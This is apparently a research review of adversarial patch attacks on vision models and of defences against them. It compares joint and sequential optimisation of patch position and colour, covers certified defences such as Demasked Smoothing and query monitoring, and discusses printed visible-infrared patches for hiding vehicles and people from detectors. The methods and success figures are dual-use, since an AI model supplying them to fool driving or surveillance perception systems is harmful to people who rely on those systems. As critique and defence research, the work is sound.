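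## Do attacks that optimise several attributes beat those that optimise one?

In most published comparisons, attacks that optimise several attributes of a patch do more damage than attacks that optimise one. AP-PCO searches for position and colour together, while OmniPatch places its patch by a fixed rule and BadPart leaves it in the centre of the image. It is much less clear whether an attacker should optimise all the attributes at once or one after another. Nearly every comparison also changes the search method, the number of queries or what the attacker knows, and most come from image classification, face recognition or object detection.

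### When does a one-at-a-time search fail?

Li and colleagues argue for optimising a patch's colour and position together. In the first-order formula given earlier, a colour's effect depends on where the patch is, so they conclude that optimising the two separately risks a poor local solution.

That conclusion needs a stronger kind of interaction than the formula establishes. Here are two made-up examples, with the fitness of each combination:

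| | Example 1: red | Example 1: blue | Example 2: red | Example 2: blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Position B | 2 | 9 | 7 | 18 |

The interaction is about equally strong in both examples. Adding the scores of A-red and B-blue and subtracting the other two scores gives 11 in Example 1 and 10 in Example 2. But only Example 1 has the trap described earlier. From A-red, changing either attribute alone lowers the score, so a one-at-a-time search stops there with a score of 5 and misses the 9. In Example 2, blue scores higher at both positions and B scores higher with both colours, so a one-at-a-time search always reaches 18.

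A trap requires the best colour to differ between positions and the best position to differ between colours, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

Restarts can also get a one-at-a-time search out of a trap. Suppose the search in Example 1 starts from a random combination, picks the better colour and then picks the better position. It reaches 9 from half the starting points, so at least one of three independent starts will reach it seven times out of eight. With 600 positions and 100 colours, trying every combination takes 60,000 queries, while one pass through the colours and then the positions takes about 700. An attacker could run that pass 85 times within 60,000 queries. Which search works better depends on how many traps there are and how much better the best combination is than the others.

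*Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes a joint and a split method for optimising a patch's pixels and placement in a white-box attack on a neural network that controls a drone. The joint method updates both in the same gradient step. The split method updates the pixels first, then optimises the placement from the current position and from several random ones, and keeps the best placement. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) applies the joint method to several patches.

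The distinction between the two approaches is also unclear in AP-PCO. The paper does not report the crossover rate, and at a low rate the search would seldom move the patch, so this "joint" search may have worked much like an alternating one.

### AP-PCO's own comparison

Li and colleagues tested whether optimising a patch's position and colours together strengthens the attack, using one model per task. They compared clean images, random patches, patches with an optimised position but random colours, and patches with both optimised. They report that optimising both gave the strongest attack.

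They present this comparison as a chart, and none of their tables gives the position-only scores. But the random-patch results show how large a difference was possible. On the crowd-counting model BL+IADM, the average error was 26 people higher with the fully optimised patch than with a random one, so position and colour could each have contributed a lot. On the fusion model UNFusion, the difference was only 0.4 dB of PSNR. On the segmentation model Openress, random patches had already done nearly all the damage, so that result is almost no evidence about joint search, and FEANet would again have been a better choice.

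The test has no colour-only condition. It can show that optimising colour as well as position improves on searching position alone, but a patch with optimised colours in a fixed place might have done just as well. The test also doesn't compare joint search with optimising position first and colour second, which is the comparison needed to support the argument for joint search.

The random patch is also a weak baseline because the search result is the best of thousands of patches, while the control apparently uses one random patch per image. If the damage from random patches followed a bell curve, the best of 4,000 would be about 3.6 standard deviations above the average. Picking the best of many random patches, with no further optimisation, might therefore account for part of the gain in crowd counting.

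### Do more colours help?

Li and colleagues also varied the number of colours in the patch. These results are more informative because every version optimises position and colour, and only the size of the colour list changes. A stronger attack raises GAME(0) and lowers mIoU and PSNR.

| Colours | Numbers to set | Crowd counting (BL+IADM), GAME(0) | Segmentation (Openress), mIoU | Fusion (Res2Fusion), PSNR |
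|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | 13.70 | 24.41% | 15.84 dB |
| 1 | 5 | 25.81 | 6.65% | 15.04 dB |
| 2 | 8 | 25.23 | 6.71% | 15.00 dB |
| 5 | 17 | 28.83 | 6.69% | 15.29 dB |
| 10 | 32 | 39.59 | 6.69% | 15.29 dB |

In crowd counting, going from one colour to ten more than doubled the added error, from 12 people to 26. Most of that increase came between five colours and ten, the largest number tested, so more colours might increase the error further. The ten-colour patch also changed the visible image less, so larger pixel changes don't explain the extra error. Its PSNR was 25.6 dB, compared with 22.9 dB for one colour, which means about half the mean squared change.

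The improvement from using ten colours instead of one could have come from better colours or from texture. Ten colours repeated across the disc make a fine pattern that a one-colour disc lacks, and this pattern may disturb the network even if the colours are random. The position-only patches in the other ablation had random colours, so if they also had ten, their score on BL+IADM would help show which explanation is right.

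The segmentation scores are all within 0.06 points of each other. As before, Openress had almost nothing left to lose.

In image fusion, the attack reduced PSNR less with five or ten colours than with one or two. A ten-colour list can repeat one colour ten times, so every one-colour patch is also a possible ten-colour patch, and allowing more colours would never lower the best fitness found by a perfect search. The larger search may therefore have missed patches as good as those the smaller one found. However, the fitness function doesn't include PSNR, and SSIM fell slightly further with ten colours (to 0.662) than with one (to 0.666), so the larger search may instead have found patches with a higher fitness that happened to do less harm to PSNR.

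### Grey, coloured and textured patches on classifiers

An earlier study of image classifiers, *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020), added attributes one step at a time. It used reinforcement learning to place patches on ImageNet photographs. The simplest version adjusts the positions and sizes of three grey rectangles, using 12 numbers. A second version also chooses each rectangle's colour, for a total of 21 numbers. Both are penalised for covering more of the image.

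The third version uses square patches of a fixed size. For each patch, the attack chooses a position in the photograph, a texture from a prepared dictionary, and the part of that texture to use. Yang and colleagues built the dictionary with VGG19, a network they didn't attack, and it has 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The table averages the untargeted results over four classifiers. Every attack reduced accuracy below 1%, so the useful comparison is how much of the image the patches covered. HPA is an older attack that places three grey rectangles by random sampling.

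| Attack | What it adjusts | Area covered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPA | Position and size | 18.4% | 10,000 |
| Grey patches | Position and size | 6.7% | 9,652 |
| Coloured patches | Position, size and colour | 5.4% | 9,683 |
| Textured patches, 2% each | Position and texture | 3.1% | 957 |

Comparing the grey and coloured versions is a fair test of adding an attribute, because they use the same search and nearly the same number of queries. Adding colour reduced the area needed by about a fifth. HPA and the grey version adjust the same attributes with different searches, and the better search reduced the area by almost two-thirds, a much larger reduction than from adding colour.

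The tenfold drop in queries with textured patches is harder to interpret, because the textured attack adds one patch at a time and stops as soon as the classifier is wrong, while the other versions keep trying to shrink the covered area. The dictionary also gives the attacker useful patterns before the first query. With larger squares, each covering 4% of the image, the textured attack covered 4.6% of the image on the MobileNet-V2 network, compared with 4.1% for the coloured attack.

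Texture made the biggest difference when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. Textured patches produced the chosen label on 99.8% of images while covering about 10% of the picture, compared with 27% of images for coloured patches covering 17%. Yang and colleagues explain that a plain patch can hide information but adds very little. The same may apply to segmentation, where an attacker who wants to create a false building probably needs a patch with more structure than AP-PCO's repeating colours.

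### Joint search in face recognition

Wei, Guo and colleagues give the best direct evidence that position and pattern interact in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022). They generated patterns at fixed places on 1,000 faces and found that each pattern tended to resemble the nearby facial feature. For example, a patch beside an eye looked like a distorted eye. They then tested finished patterns at every allowed position on the face. In the examples they show, a pattern worked mainly near where they had generated it, and the model's confidence in the wrong identity fell as the patch moved away.

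This is a serious problem for an attacker who finishes the pattern before choosing the position, but less so for one who alternates between adjusting the pattern and the position, because the pattern can adapt after each move. Small moves may still leave the patch stuck in one part of the face.

They compared their attack with methods that adjust one or both attributes. Each figure below is an average over six tests, covering three face-recognition networks and two goals (avoiding recognition and being recognised as a chosen person). The query counts include only successful attacks.

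| Attack | What it adjusts | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDE | Position of a fixed pattern | 39.0% | 519 |
| GenAP | Pattern at a fixed position, by transfer | 42.1% | None |
| ZO-AdaMM | Pattern at a fixed position | 46.8% | 2,624 |
| LO | Pattern and position in turn | 55.1% | 2,028 |
| PatchAttack | Texture and position | 61.7% | 2,332 |
| Wei and colleagues | Pattern and position together | 65.6% | 34 |

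All three attacks that adjust both the patch's pattern and its position beat the three that adjust only one. LO and ZO-AdaMM are probably the most similar pair, since both estimate gradients by querying the target. LO, from *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020), alternates changes to the pattern with small moves up, down, left or right. Moving the patch raised success by 8 points and required fewer queries.

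The simultaneous attack's advantage over LO is a poor measure of the benefit of joint search, because the two attacks have different resources. Wei and colleagues use three surrogate models. For each query, a small neural network chooses the patch's position, a weight for each surrogate and a step size. The surrogates' gradients then produce the whole pattern on the attacker's own computer. The search therefore sets about six numbers, while LO has to set 2,250 colour values for a patch of the same size (25 × 30 pixels). Having so few values to search explains how the attack can succeed after a few dozen queries, and would probably help an alternating search too.

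PatchAttack prepares its textures in advance, so Wei and colleagues call it a two-step method. But during the attack it chooses texture and position together, with a single reward for both. The 4-point difference between their attack and PatchAttack therefore doesn't show that simultaneous search beats two-step search.

Their ablation also shows how much the surrogates matter. When they fixed the weights and step size and searched only for position, average success was still 69.8%. This is not strong evidence for position alone, because the surrogates made a new pattern for every position tried, which makes the "position-only" version a nested search over position and pattern. RHDE, which moves an unchanged pattern, succeeded far less often.

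Optimising several attributes jointly and then refining one can also help. In another test on the network FaceNet, Wei and colleagues fixed the position found by their joint search and refined only the pattern, using estimated gradients. This raised the success rate for impersonating a chosen person from 72.8% to 87.4%, but it also raised the average number of queries from 27 to 1,311. Refining a random starting pattern instead succeeded 50.5% of the time and took 2,874 queries.

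Every comparison with a pattern-only attack depends on where that attack fixes its patch. On all three networks, more than 80% of the jointly optimised patches ended up on the forehead or between the eyebrows. An attacker who knew this could fix the patch there and lose less by optimising only the pattern than the table's averages suggest.

### Content, position and shape in depth estimation

The clearest numbers on the effect of adding attributes in dense prediction come from a white-box attack by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), described in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*. They used patches covering about a ninth of a car to try to make the whole car look further away to Monodepth2, and measured the average depth error over the car.

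| What the attack optimised | Depth error |
|---|---|
| Pixels only, in a fixed rectangle | 16.5 m |
| Pixels, position and shape together, in a rectangle | 19.2 m |
| Pixels first, then position and shape | 2.9 m |

Letting the rectangle move and change its proportions raised the error by 2.7 metres, or 16%, but the pixels caused most of the damage. Zhao and colleagues don't report results for several starting positions, so the gain may partly depend on where the fixed rectangle was.

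The sequential attack in the third row may have failed badly because it discarded most of the patch after optimising the pixels, which is also how Zhao and colleagues explain the result. It first optimised a patch as large as the entire car, then froze the pixels and used differential evolution to choose a curved outline that kept only about a ninth of the patch. The joint attack used gradients for everything, so the two attacks differ in search method as well as order. A fairer sequential attack would start with the small patch from the first row, adjust its outline and then optimise its pixels again.

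More flexible shapes made little difference. Three numbers define a circle, four a rectangle and eight a quadrilateral with sloping sides. When the goal was to make the car look further away, all three shapes gave errors of 19.2 to 19.3 metres. When the goal was to blend the car into the background, the circle and quadrilateral both gave errors of 11.7 metres, and the rectangle 9.5 metres.

The choice of loss mattered much more than position or shape. The error was 7.3 metres with a loss that counted only the area under the patch, and 19.2 metres when a term for the rest of the car was added. An attacker with limited time might therefore gain more from choosing a better loss than from optimising another attribute.

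### Attacks on infrared detectors

#### Size, shape and position without texture

*HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tries to hide people from an infrared detector with warming and cooling pads. Each pad appears as a block of nearly uniform brightness, so the attack adjusts size, shape and position but not texture. It builds each shape from the cells of a 3 × 3 grid.

The search uses particle swarm optimisation, in which each candidate moves partly towards its own best result so far and partly towards the group's best result. The table shows the share of people the detector missed for blocks of different widths, measured relative to the person's height.

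| Blocks and width | Random | Random, without overlaps | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 block, 12% | 2.2% | 3.5% | 8.4% |
| 4 blocks, 12% | 17.8% | 23.9% | 40.4% |
| 5 blocks, 16% | 46.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| 7 blocks, 16% | 64.6% | 88.4% | 89.9% |

Optimisation helped most with a moderate number of blocks. With many large blocks, random placement without overlaps worked just as well, presumably because the blocks hid so much of the person. Random placement could also match optimisation for a large patch on a segmentation model, so a fair comparison of search methods needs patches small enough for position to matter.

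*HOTCOLD Block* presents its results as showing how size, shape and position compare with texture and structure. It has no version that optimises only size, only shape or only position, so the results can't show which of these mattered. Its four plain blocks did better than two earlier infrared attacks that use patterned patches, while covering a similar total area. Spreading that area over several places may have helped as much as the choice of shapes.

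#### Shape first, colour second

Hu and Shi (2023), in *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors*, first use particle swarm optimisation to choose the outline of an eight-cornered infrared patch, which is described by 16 numbers. They then use it to fill the same outline with coloured squares for the visible image. With their usual 18 × 18 grid, the colours add another 972 numbers.

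The two-stage attack made both YOLOv3 detectors, one for visible images and one for infrared, fail on 98.2% of vehicles. An earlier attack that optimised the shape of a white patch succeeded on 89.7%. With one colour in the grid, the two-stage attack succeeded on 90.0%, so using several colours added about 8 percentage points. A 6 × 6 grid reached 97.8%, and larger grids barely improved on it.

This shows that a sequential attack can work very well, at least on an easy target. The attack took 43 queries on average, but its population has 100 candidates, so many attacks must have succeeded with one of the initial random patches, before the swarm had moved. The patch is also large. If each corner lies in the middle of its allowed area, the outline covers 44% of the vehicle's box. Hu and Shi don't report a test with a random patch of the same size, so occlusion could explain much of the success.

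Hu and Shi don't try a joint search in the test on both detectors, where 98% success would leave little room for improvement. The transformer detector DETR would be a more useful target, because the attack succeeded on only half the vehicles against it and used 580 queries on average.

### The cost of more attributes

Every added attribute gives the attacker more possible patches but leaves fewer queries for each number being optimised. The table compares four searches with 4,020 queries each, which is what AP-PCO would use with a population of 20. The last column shows how closely a gradient estimated from 20 random trials should match the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. It is calculated with the formula from the discussion of BadPart.

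| What the search adjusts | Numbers to set | Queries per number | Match after 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 2 | 2,010 | 0.98 |
| Position and one colour | 5 | 804 | 0.91 |
| Position and ten colours | 32 | 126 | 0.63 |
| Every pixel of a 57 × 57 patch | 9,747 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

These values are only a rough guide, because fitness can jump when a patch moves and so may have no useful gradient with respect to position. But they show why optimising free pixels takes many queries and optimising position alone takes few. In a 640 × 480 image, a disc with a radius of 40 pixels has only 609 possible centres on a grid with 20-pixel spacing. An attacker could try all of them and still have about 3,400 of the 4,020 queries left. Trying three levels for each of the 30 values in a ten-colour list would take about 200 trillion queries.

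AP-PCO's short colour list is a compromise between these extremes. The surrogate-based attack on face recognition compromises differently, by allowing detailed patterns but searching over only a few numbers that control them. An attack on segmentation could similarly use surrogate models to generate the pixels and queries to choose the position.

Attackers can also divide their queries unequally between attributes. For targeted attacks, Croce and colleagues reduce the share of queries that Patch-RS uses to optimise position from one in five to one in ten, because the patches are larger and so have more pixels to set and fewer possible positions.

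MohajerAnsari et al. and Guo et al. also optimise several attributes, but neither compares joint search with alternating search using the same number of queries.

### A test that would settle the question

An experimenter could first test whether the best positions depend on colour by pasting 20 patches of different colours at each of the 609 grid positions and recording the damage. This would take 12,180 queries per image. If the same positions were best for nearly every patch, choosing the position first would lose very little. If the best positions varied between patches, there would be a stronger case for optimising position and colour together. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* separates appearance from placement in this way for image classifiers, but segmentation models need their own maps of the damage at each position.

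The main experiment would compare these attacks on the same images:

| Attack | Position | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Best random patch | Random | Random |
| Position only | Optimised | Random, then fixed |
| Colour only | Fixed | Optimised |
| Sequential | Optimised first | Optimised second |
| Alternating | Optimised in turn | Optimised in turn |
| Joint | Optimised together | Optimised together |

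Every attack would get the same number of queries, including the one that keeps the best random patch. All the others would use differential evolution with the same patch size and starting population wherever possible. The colour-only attack should run from several fixed positions, since a single bad one would make it look weaker than it is. The sequential attack should run in both orders.

Comparing the best random patch with the position-only, colour-only and joint attacks would measure the interaction between position and colour. Suppose these four attacks lowered mIoU by 2, 10, 15 and 40 points respectively. Position alone adds 8 points to the random patch's effect and colour alone adds 13, so without interaction the joint attack should lower mIoU by about 23 points. The other 17 points would come from combining the two attributes. But if the alternating attack lowered mIoU by 39 points,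 searching for both at once would add only one point. The published studies rarely separate the effect of combining attributes from the effect of searching for them at once.

FEANet and SGFNet would be suitable segmentation models because random patches do them little damage and optimised patches do much more. Damage should be measured only on pixels outside the patch, so that covering small objects doesn't raise an attack's score. The comparison would also need several query limits, such as 500, 2,000 and 8,000, because a position search may be more effective with few queries and a joint search more effective with many.

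With 100 images, the test could detect a moderate difference between two attacks but not a very small one. If the difference had a standard deviation of 10 points across images, the standard error of the average would be 1 point, and a gap of less than about 2 points could be chance. Running all six attacks once with the largest limit would take 4.8 million queries per model, or a little under three days on the experimenter's own machine at 20 image pairs per second.

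## Which defences work, and do the patches still work when printed?

Most of the attacks described so far pasted a digital patch into an image and sent it to an undefended model. In practice, an operator might filter the image, check the model's output or monitor queries, and a printed patch also has to work when seen through a camera. The published tests of filtering are weak. One defence gives segmentation models a mathematical guarantee, but it has a major drawback. Very few measurements of printed patches are available.

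### Filtering the image

JPEG compression discards fine detail, and a median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. Li and colleagues tested both defences against AP-PCO, but only on crowd counting. The clean and unfiltered scores match those of BL+IADM.

| Input | GAME(0) | GAME(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 13.70 | 28.64 |
| Patched | 40.55 | 63.68 |
| Patched, then JPEG | 30.08 | 52.70 |
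| Patched, then median filter | 30.22 | 54.38 |

Each filter removed a little under 40% of the error that the patch had added to the total count, so most of that error remained at the settings used, which Li and colleagues don't report. A lower JPEG quality or a wider median window might remove more of it, but would also blur the people the model has to count.

The table also has no row for clean images after filtering. If the median filter alone raised the clean error from 14 to 17 people, for example, the patch would account for only 13 of the remaining errors instead of 16, and the filter would be a better defence than it appears from the table.

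The partial success makes sense because both filters blur AP-PCO's fine ten-colour pattern but leave a disc of roughly the average colour in its place. After filtering, the patch still added about 16 people to the error. An optimised one-colour disc of the same size added 12, so the filters may have removed most of the benefit of using ten colours.

Li and colleagues also tested an anomaly detector, which flagged only 22% of the attacked images. The detector compares the predicted density map with the true annotation, which no operator would have for a live image. The 22% also means little because they give no threshold or false-alarm rate. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more clean images.

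They conclude that their patches are strongly robust to classical defences. That conclusion is too broad, because they tested only two general-purpose filters and a detector that nobody could deploy. None of the three tries to find and remove the patch. The test also doesn't seem to let the attacker adapt to the defence, although a query-based attacker would do so automatically. If a service filters every upload, it also filters the attacker's queries, so the search favours patches that survive the filter.

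A better attack may also break any defence that researchers have only tested against existing attacks, including the cap on attention weights proposed by Yuan and colleagues. Certified defences avoid this problem because they come with a proven limit on the effect of any patch up to a given size.

### Demasked Smoothing

Certified defences offer two kinds of guarantee. With certified recovery, the output stays the same whatever the patch contains and wherever it is. *CrossCert* (2024) defines this formally: a defence g certifies a clean image x if g(x′) = g(x) for every patched version x′. Certified detection is weaker, since the patch may change the output as long as the change sets off an alert.

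Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, presented Demasked Smoothing, which they believe was the first defence to give either guarantee for segmentation. It works with any segmentation model, without retraining, and gives a separate guarantee for each pixel:

1. Make several copies of the image and hide a different part of each one.
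2. Fill in the hidden parts with an inpainting model, which guesses missing content from what is still visible.
3. Run the segmentation model on every copy.
4. Compare the label maps pixel by pixel.

Filling in the hidden pixels is essential because the model must label them too. If they stay black, it tends to treat them as a separate object. In a test on 200 images, leaving them black cut the share of pixels with a detection guarantee from 63% to 21%.

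#### Why detection works

For detection, each copy hides one vertical strip, and the strips overlap enough that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. If the patch is at most W′ pixels wide and the strips are W″ wide, each strip can start W″ − W′ + 1 pixels after the previous one. For an image 512 pixels wide and a patch 51 pixels wide (about 1% of the image's area if both are square), strips 100 pixels wide can start 50 pixels apart, so ten copies are enough.

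Let f(x) be the ordinary label map of the clean image x, and S_k(x) the map from copy k after inpainting. A pixel passes the check if f(x) and all the S_k(x) give it the same label. Now suppose an attacker adds a patch, which turns x into x′, and strip k hides it. Copy k is then identical with and without the patch, so S_k(x′) = S_k(x). If the pixel passes the check on both images, then

f(x′) = S_k(x′) = S_k(x) = f(x)

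and its label can't have changed. For a pixel that passes on the clean image, any change of label must therefore cause an alert.

A pixel that already fails on the clean image has no such protection. The attacker may be able to change its label to the same new one in every copy, which would remove the alert.

#### Why recovery works

Recovery uses the opposite kind of mask. The defence divides the image into columns as wide as the largest expected patch and shows each column in exactly one of the masked copies. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two copies.

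The final label at each pixel is the majority vote. With five copies that all agree, a patch can change at most two votes, so the original label still wins by at least three to two. In general, if a patch can affect T copies, the guarantee needs at least 2T + 1 copies in total.

Each of the five copies shows only about a fifth of the image, and the inpainting model fills in the rest. Recovery is therefore much less accurate than detection, which leaves the ordinary label map unchanged.

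#### What the guarantee covers

Yatsura and colleagues average their main results over each dataset's validation images and count a pixel as certified only if its label is also correct. The detection results are for patches covering up to 1% of the image and the recovery results are for patches covering up to 0.5%, so the two shares of certified pixels aren't directly comparable.

| Dataset and model | Ordinary mIoU | Detection: certified pixels | Recovery: certified pixels | Recovery: mIoU |
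|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, BEiT-B | 53.1% | 63.6% | 46.2% | 24.9% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K, PSPNet | 37.8% | 47.1% | 29.5% | 21.9% |

On ADE20K, the recovery guarantee reduces the model's mIoU by more than half, even without an attack. That loss is hard to accept in a car, where nearly all scenes would be clean.

Detection does not reduce accuracy, but it causes many false alerts. The reported rate on clean ADE20K images is 20%. Yatsura and colleagues define this as a share of the correctly labelled pixels, but the figures are consistent only if it is a share of all pixels. Certified pixels and false alerts add up to 83.6% of the image with both vertical and horizontal strips, as expected if 83.6% is the model's ordinary accuracy. On this reading, about 24% of correctly labelled pixels trigger an alert. An operator would need some way to distinguish these constant false alerts from a real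 attack.

The share of certified pixels also overstates how well the defence works, because large, common classes dominate it. When every class counts equally, the guaranteed recall on ADE20K is 33% for detection and 13% for recovery. One baseline labelled most of each image as "wall" and had an mIoU of 0.4%, yet 28% of its pixels were certified and correct. Small objects are a basic problem for any such defence, since a patch can cover one completely.

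Within these limits, the guarantee is far stronger than any test result, because it holds against white-box and black-box attackers, however they search and whether they optimise colour, position or both. But it depends on patch size. In a 640 × 480 image, the smallest square that contains AP-PCO's usual disc covers 2.1% of the area, so neither column of certified pixels applies to it. Yatsura and colleagues report that detection still works well for patches of up to 5%, while recovery gets steadily worse as patches grow to 2%.

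Certification is also slow. On five GPUs, certifying the 2,000 ADE20K images took 1.2 hours for recovery and 2 hours for detection, or about 11 and 18 GPU-seconds per image.

#### Certifying an image that may already contain a patch

The published percentages are calculated on clean images, but a deployed system doesn't know whether its input is clean. Recovery can handle this because, when all the copies of the received image agree on a pixel, that pixel is guaranteed to have the same label in any image that differs from the received one by a single patch. This includes the clean image if the attack changed only one patch.

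To estimate how often this would succeed on attacked images, Yatsura and colleagues required the vote to withstand two patches at once, which takes nine copies instead of five. For patches covering 0.1% of the image, they could certify 42% of ADE20K pixels. The detection guarantee can't be extended to attacked images this way, because it requires knowing whether the pixel passed on the clean image.

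#### Where the figures stand in 2026

*MRCert*, an October 2026 paper on certifying images that already contain a patch, still cites Yatsura and colleagues for segmentation. Its short review of other certified defences includes newer masking methods but gives no later figures for segmentation. The 63% and 46% from 2022 therefore remain the reference results, although such a short review could easily have missed a successor.

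Newer models would probably improve the figures, since the defence can use any segmentation or inpainting model. Replacing BEiT-B with its larger version raised certified detection only from 63.6% to 65.4%. Changing the inpainting model made a bigger difference. In a recovery test on 200 images, the defence certified 32% of pixels with an older inpainting model and 47% with the one used in the main experiments.

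The method doesn't transfer directly to depth or crowd counting. Two depth estimates almost never agree exactly at a pixel, as two label maps can, so the defence would need a tolerance and a new proof. Cheng and colleagues similarly note that PatchCleanser, a certified defence for classifiers, can't be applied directly to models that output continuous values because it relies on changes in the predicted class.

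### Monitoring queries

A provider can also try to stop the attacker before the patch is finished. A black-box search often sends thousands of images that differ only slightly, which ordinary users rarely do. Blacklight, a monitoring system designed for classifiers, computes a compact fingerprint of each incoming image and raises an alert when the fingerprint matches an earlier one. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Blacklight did not detect BadPart's queries.

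That result covers one monitor and one attack. Li and colleagues did not test AP-PCO against monitoring, but the attack might be easier to catch because it repeatedly queries the same scene. Limiting the number of requests would slow either attack. Monitoring does not help against a pure transfer attack or an attacker who owns a copy of the device and can query it privately.

### Printed patches and segmentation

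A digital attack controls the exact value of every pixel under the patch. When the patch is printed, the printer and the lighting change its colours, and the camera's distance and angle change how it appears in the image. Attackers usually compensate with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the patch's average effect over many simulated changes in size, angle and brightness.

Nesti and colleagues tried this for segmentation in 2022, with patches designed for a particular driving scene. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) reports that EOT patches were more effective than ordinary ones, both in the CARLA driving simulator and in the real world. It also notes that the segmentation models were harder to corrupt than classifiers and detectors usually are. The real-world patches were still weaker than the digital ones, and the models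 are now several years old.

Also in 2022, Kontár and Horváth tested printed patches by photographing ten arrangements of simple objects from ten viewpoints each, but they show only one success. The network's output on real photographs was noisy even without a patch.

*Adversarial Manhole* (2024) uses patches that look like manhole covers to attack depth and segmentation models. The patches worked in simulated driving scenes, which can vary the viewpoint and lighting but can't fully reproduce the effects of a real printer, road surface and camera.

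#### AP-PCO in a corridor

Li and colleagues tested AP-PCO in a laboratory corridor on crowd counting, segmentation and image fusion. They report the results only as pictures, with no error figures, success rate or printed random patch for comparison. The test shows that the attack can have some effect outside a digital image, but not how large or reliable that effect is. They say changes in viewing angle and lighting may weaken the patch, and leave a systematic study to future work.

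Distance is probably another problem. The camera would capture the digital patch's pixel-by-pixel pattern only if the printed dots lined up with the camera's pixels, which can't happen reliably once the camera moves. At most distances the camera would blend neighbouring colours, much as the filters do, and the patch would look closer to a plain disc. AP-PCO also optimises each patch for one image and doesn't average over viewpoints the way EOT does.

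### What a thermal camera sees

The infrared half of the patch has a more basic problem, because a thermal camera responds to a surface's temperature and emissivity, not its printed colours. A sheet of paper with the same temperature and emissivity all over looks uniform to the camera, whatever is printed on it.

This matters most for crowd counting, where the infrared patch caused most of BL+IADM's loss of accuracy. If a printed patch failed to create the infrared pattern, it might reduce accuracy little more than the visible patch did alone, even if its colours were perfect.

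Two attacks on visible-infrared object detectors try to solve the problem, one with sunlight and the other with materials.

#### Colour and sunlight

*CDUPatch* uses the fact that dark surfaces absorb more sunlight than pale ones and become warmer. Its physical model gives the surface temperature as

T_surface = (αG / (εσ) + T_ambient⁴)^(1/4)

where α is the share of sunlight that the colour absorbs, G is the strength of the sunlight, ε is the emissivity, σ is a physical constant and T_ambient is the temperature of the surroundings. The paper gives α as about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. With bright sun of 800 watts per square metre, an emissivity of 0.9 and surroundings at 20 °C, the formula predicts about 110 °C for black and 47 °C for white. The first figure is far too high for a foam board outdoors, because the formula ignores the air that cools it, but the direction of the effect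 is right.

The attack's colours come from the mapping learned from printed boards, not from this formula. On the detector YOLOv5, the mapping raised the success rate in infrared images from 21% to 74%.

For the physical test, the team printed patches 1.2 metres wide on foam boards, put them on car roofs and filmed them from drones. They report that three patches worked at distances from 10 or 20 metres up to 90 or 100 metres, and from every side of the car, as long as the car's heading was within 50 or 60 degrees of the camera's. The table of working ranges gives no success rates.

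They also compared the optimised patch with boards in plain colours:

| Patch | Success, visible | Success, infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Plain (five colours) | 2.9–5.5% | 4.6–10.9% |
| Optimised | 71.5% | 75.6% |

This is a good control because it shows that covering part of the roof isn't enough to hide the car. The caption describes the comparison as real-world, but 71.5% is also the paper's digital result for YOLOv5 on the team's own dataset, so it is unclear whether the percentages come from printed boards or digital images.

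The method also needs sunlight, because when solar radiation (G) is zero, the formula gives every colour the same temperature and the infrared pattern vanishes. The paper describes solar radiation as always present in sunny or cloudy weather, which leaves out the night, when thermal cameras are most useful. In digital tests on LLVIP, a dataset of low-light scenes, it reports success rates of 63 to 73%. The infrared patterns in those tests were learned from boards in daylight, so the rates may be of little use for predicting how a printed patch would perform in the dark. The effect would also be weak in an indoor corridor like the one in the AP-PCO test.

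#### Materials

MEC-Patch, by Huang and colleagues, relies on materials with different emissivities instead, so it doesn't need sunlight, though its simulation ignores reflected heat.

Their ablation supports modelling the materials. When they replaced the material model with a simple rule for infrared brightness, the success rate against YOLOv5 on infrared images fell from 76.8% to 17.4%. But their simulator also assumes that emissivity determines infrared brightness, so the ablation can't show whether a real camera would record the same pattern.

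They also tested the patches in simulated snow, desert and city scenes at night. The table gives the range over five detectors.

| Patch | Success in simulated scenes |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.4–1.4% |
| UNIAP, an earlier visible-infrared patch | 15.2–21.4% |
| MEC-Patch | 53.5–59.0% |

MEC-Patch clearly beat both alternatives, but its rates were lower than the 64 to 82% that Huang and colleagues report on DroneVehicle. All these figures come from datasets and simulations, and Huang and colleagues report no test of a physical patch.

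Building such a patch might reveal further limits. Huang and colleagues want materials that look alike but differ in infrared, such as dark-coated aluminium with an emissivity of about 0.25 beside dark ceramic at 0.85. But their table of materials lists black anodised aluminium at 0.55 and deep black anodised aluminium at 0.82. The aluminium finishes at 0.25 are natural, red, green and gold. A patch that looks uniformly black would therefore have much less infrared contrast than their example suggests. They expect small errors in cutting and coating to matter little, but they haven't measured the effect.
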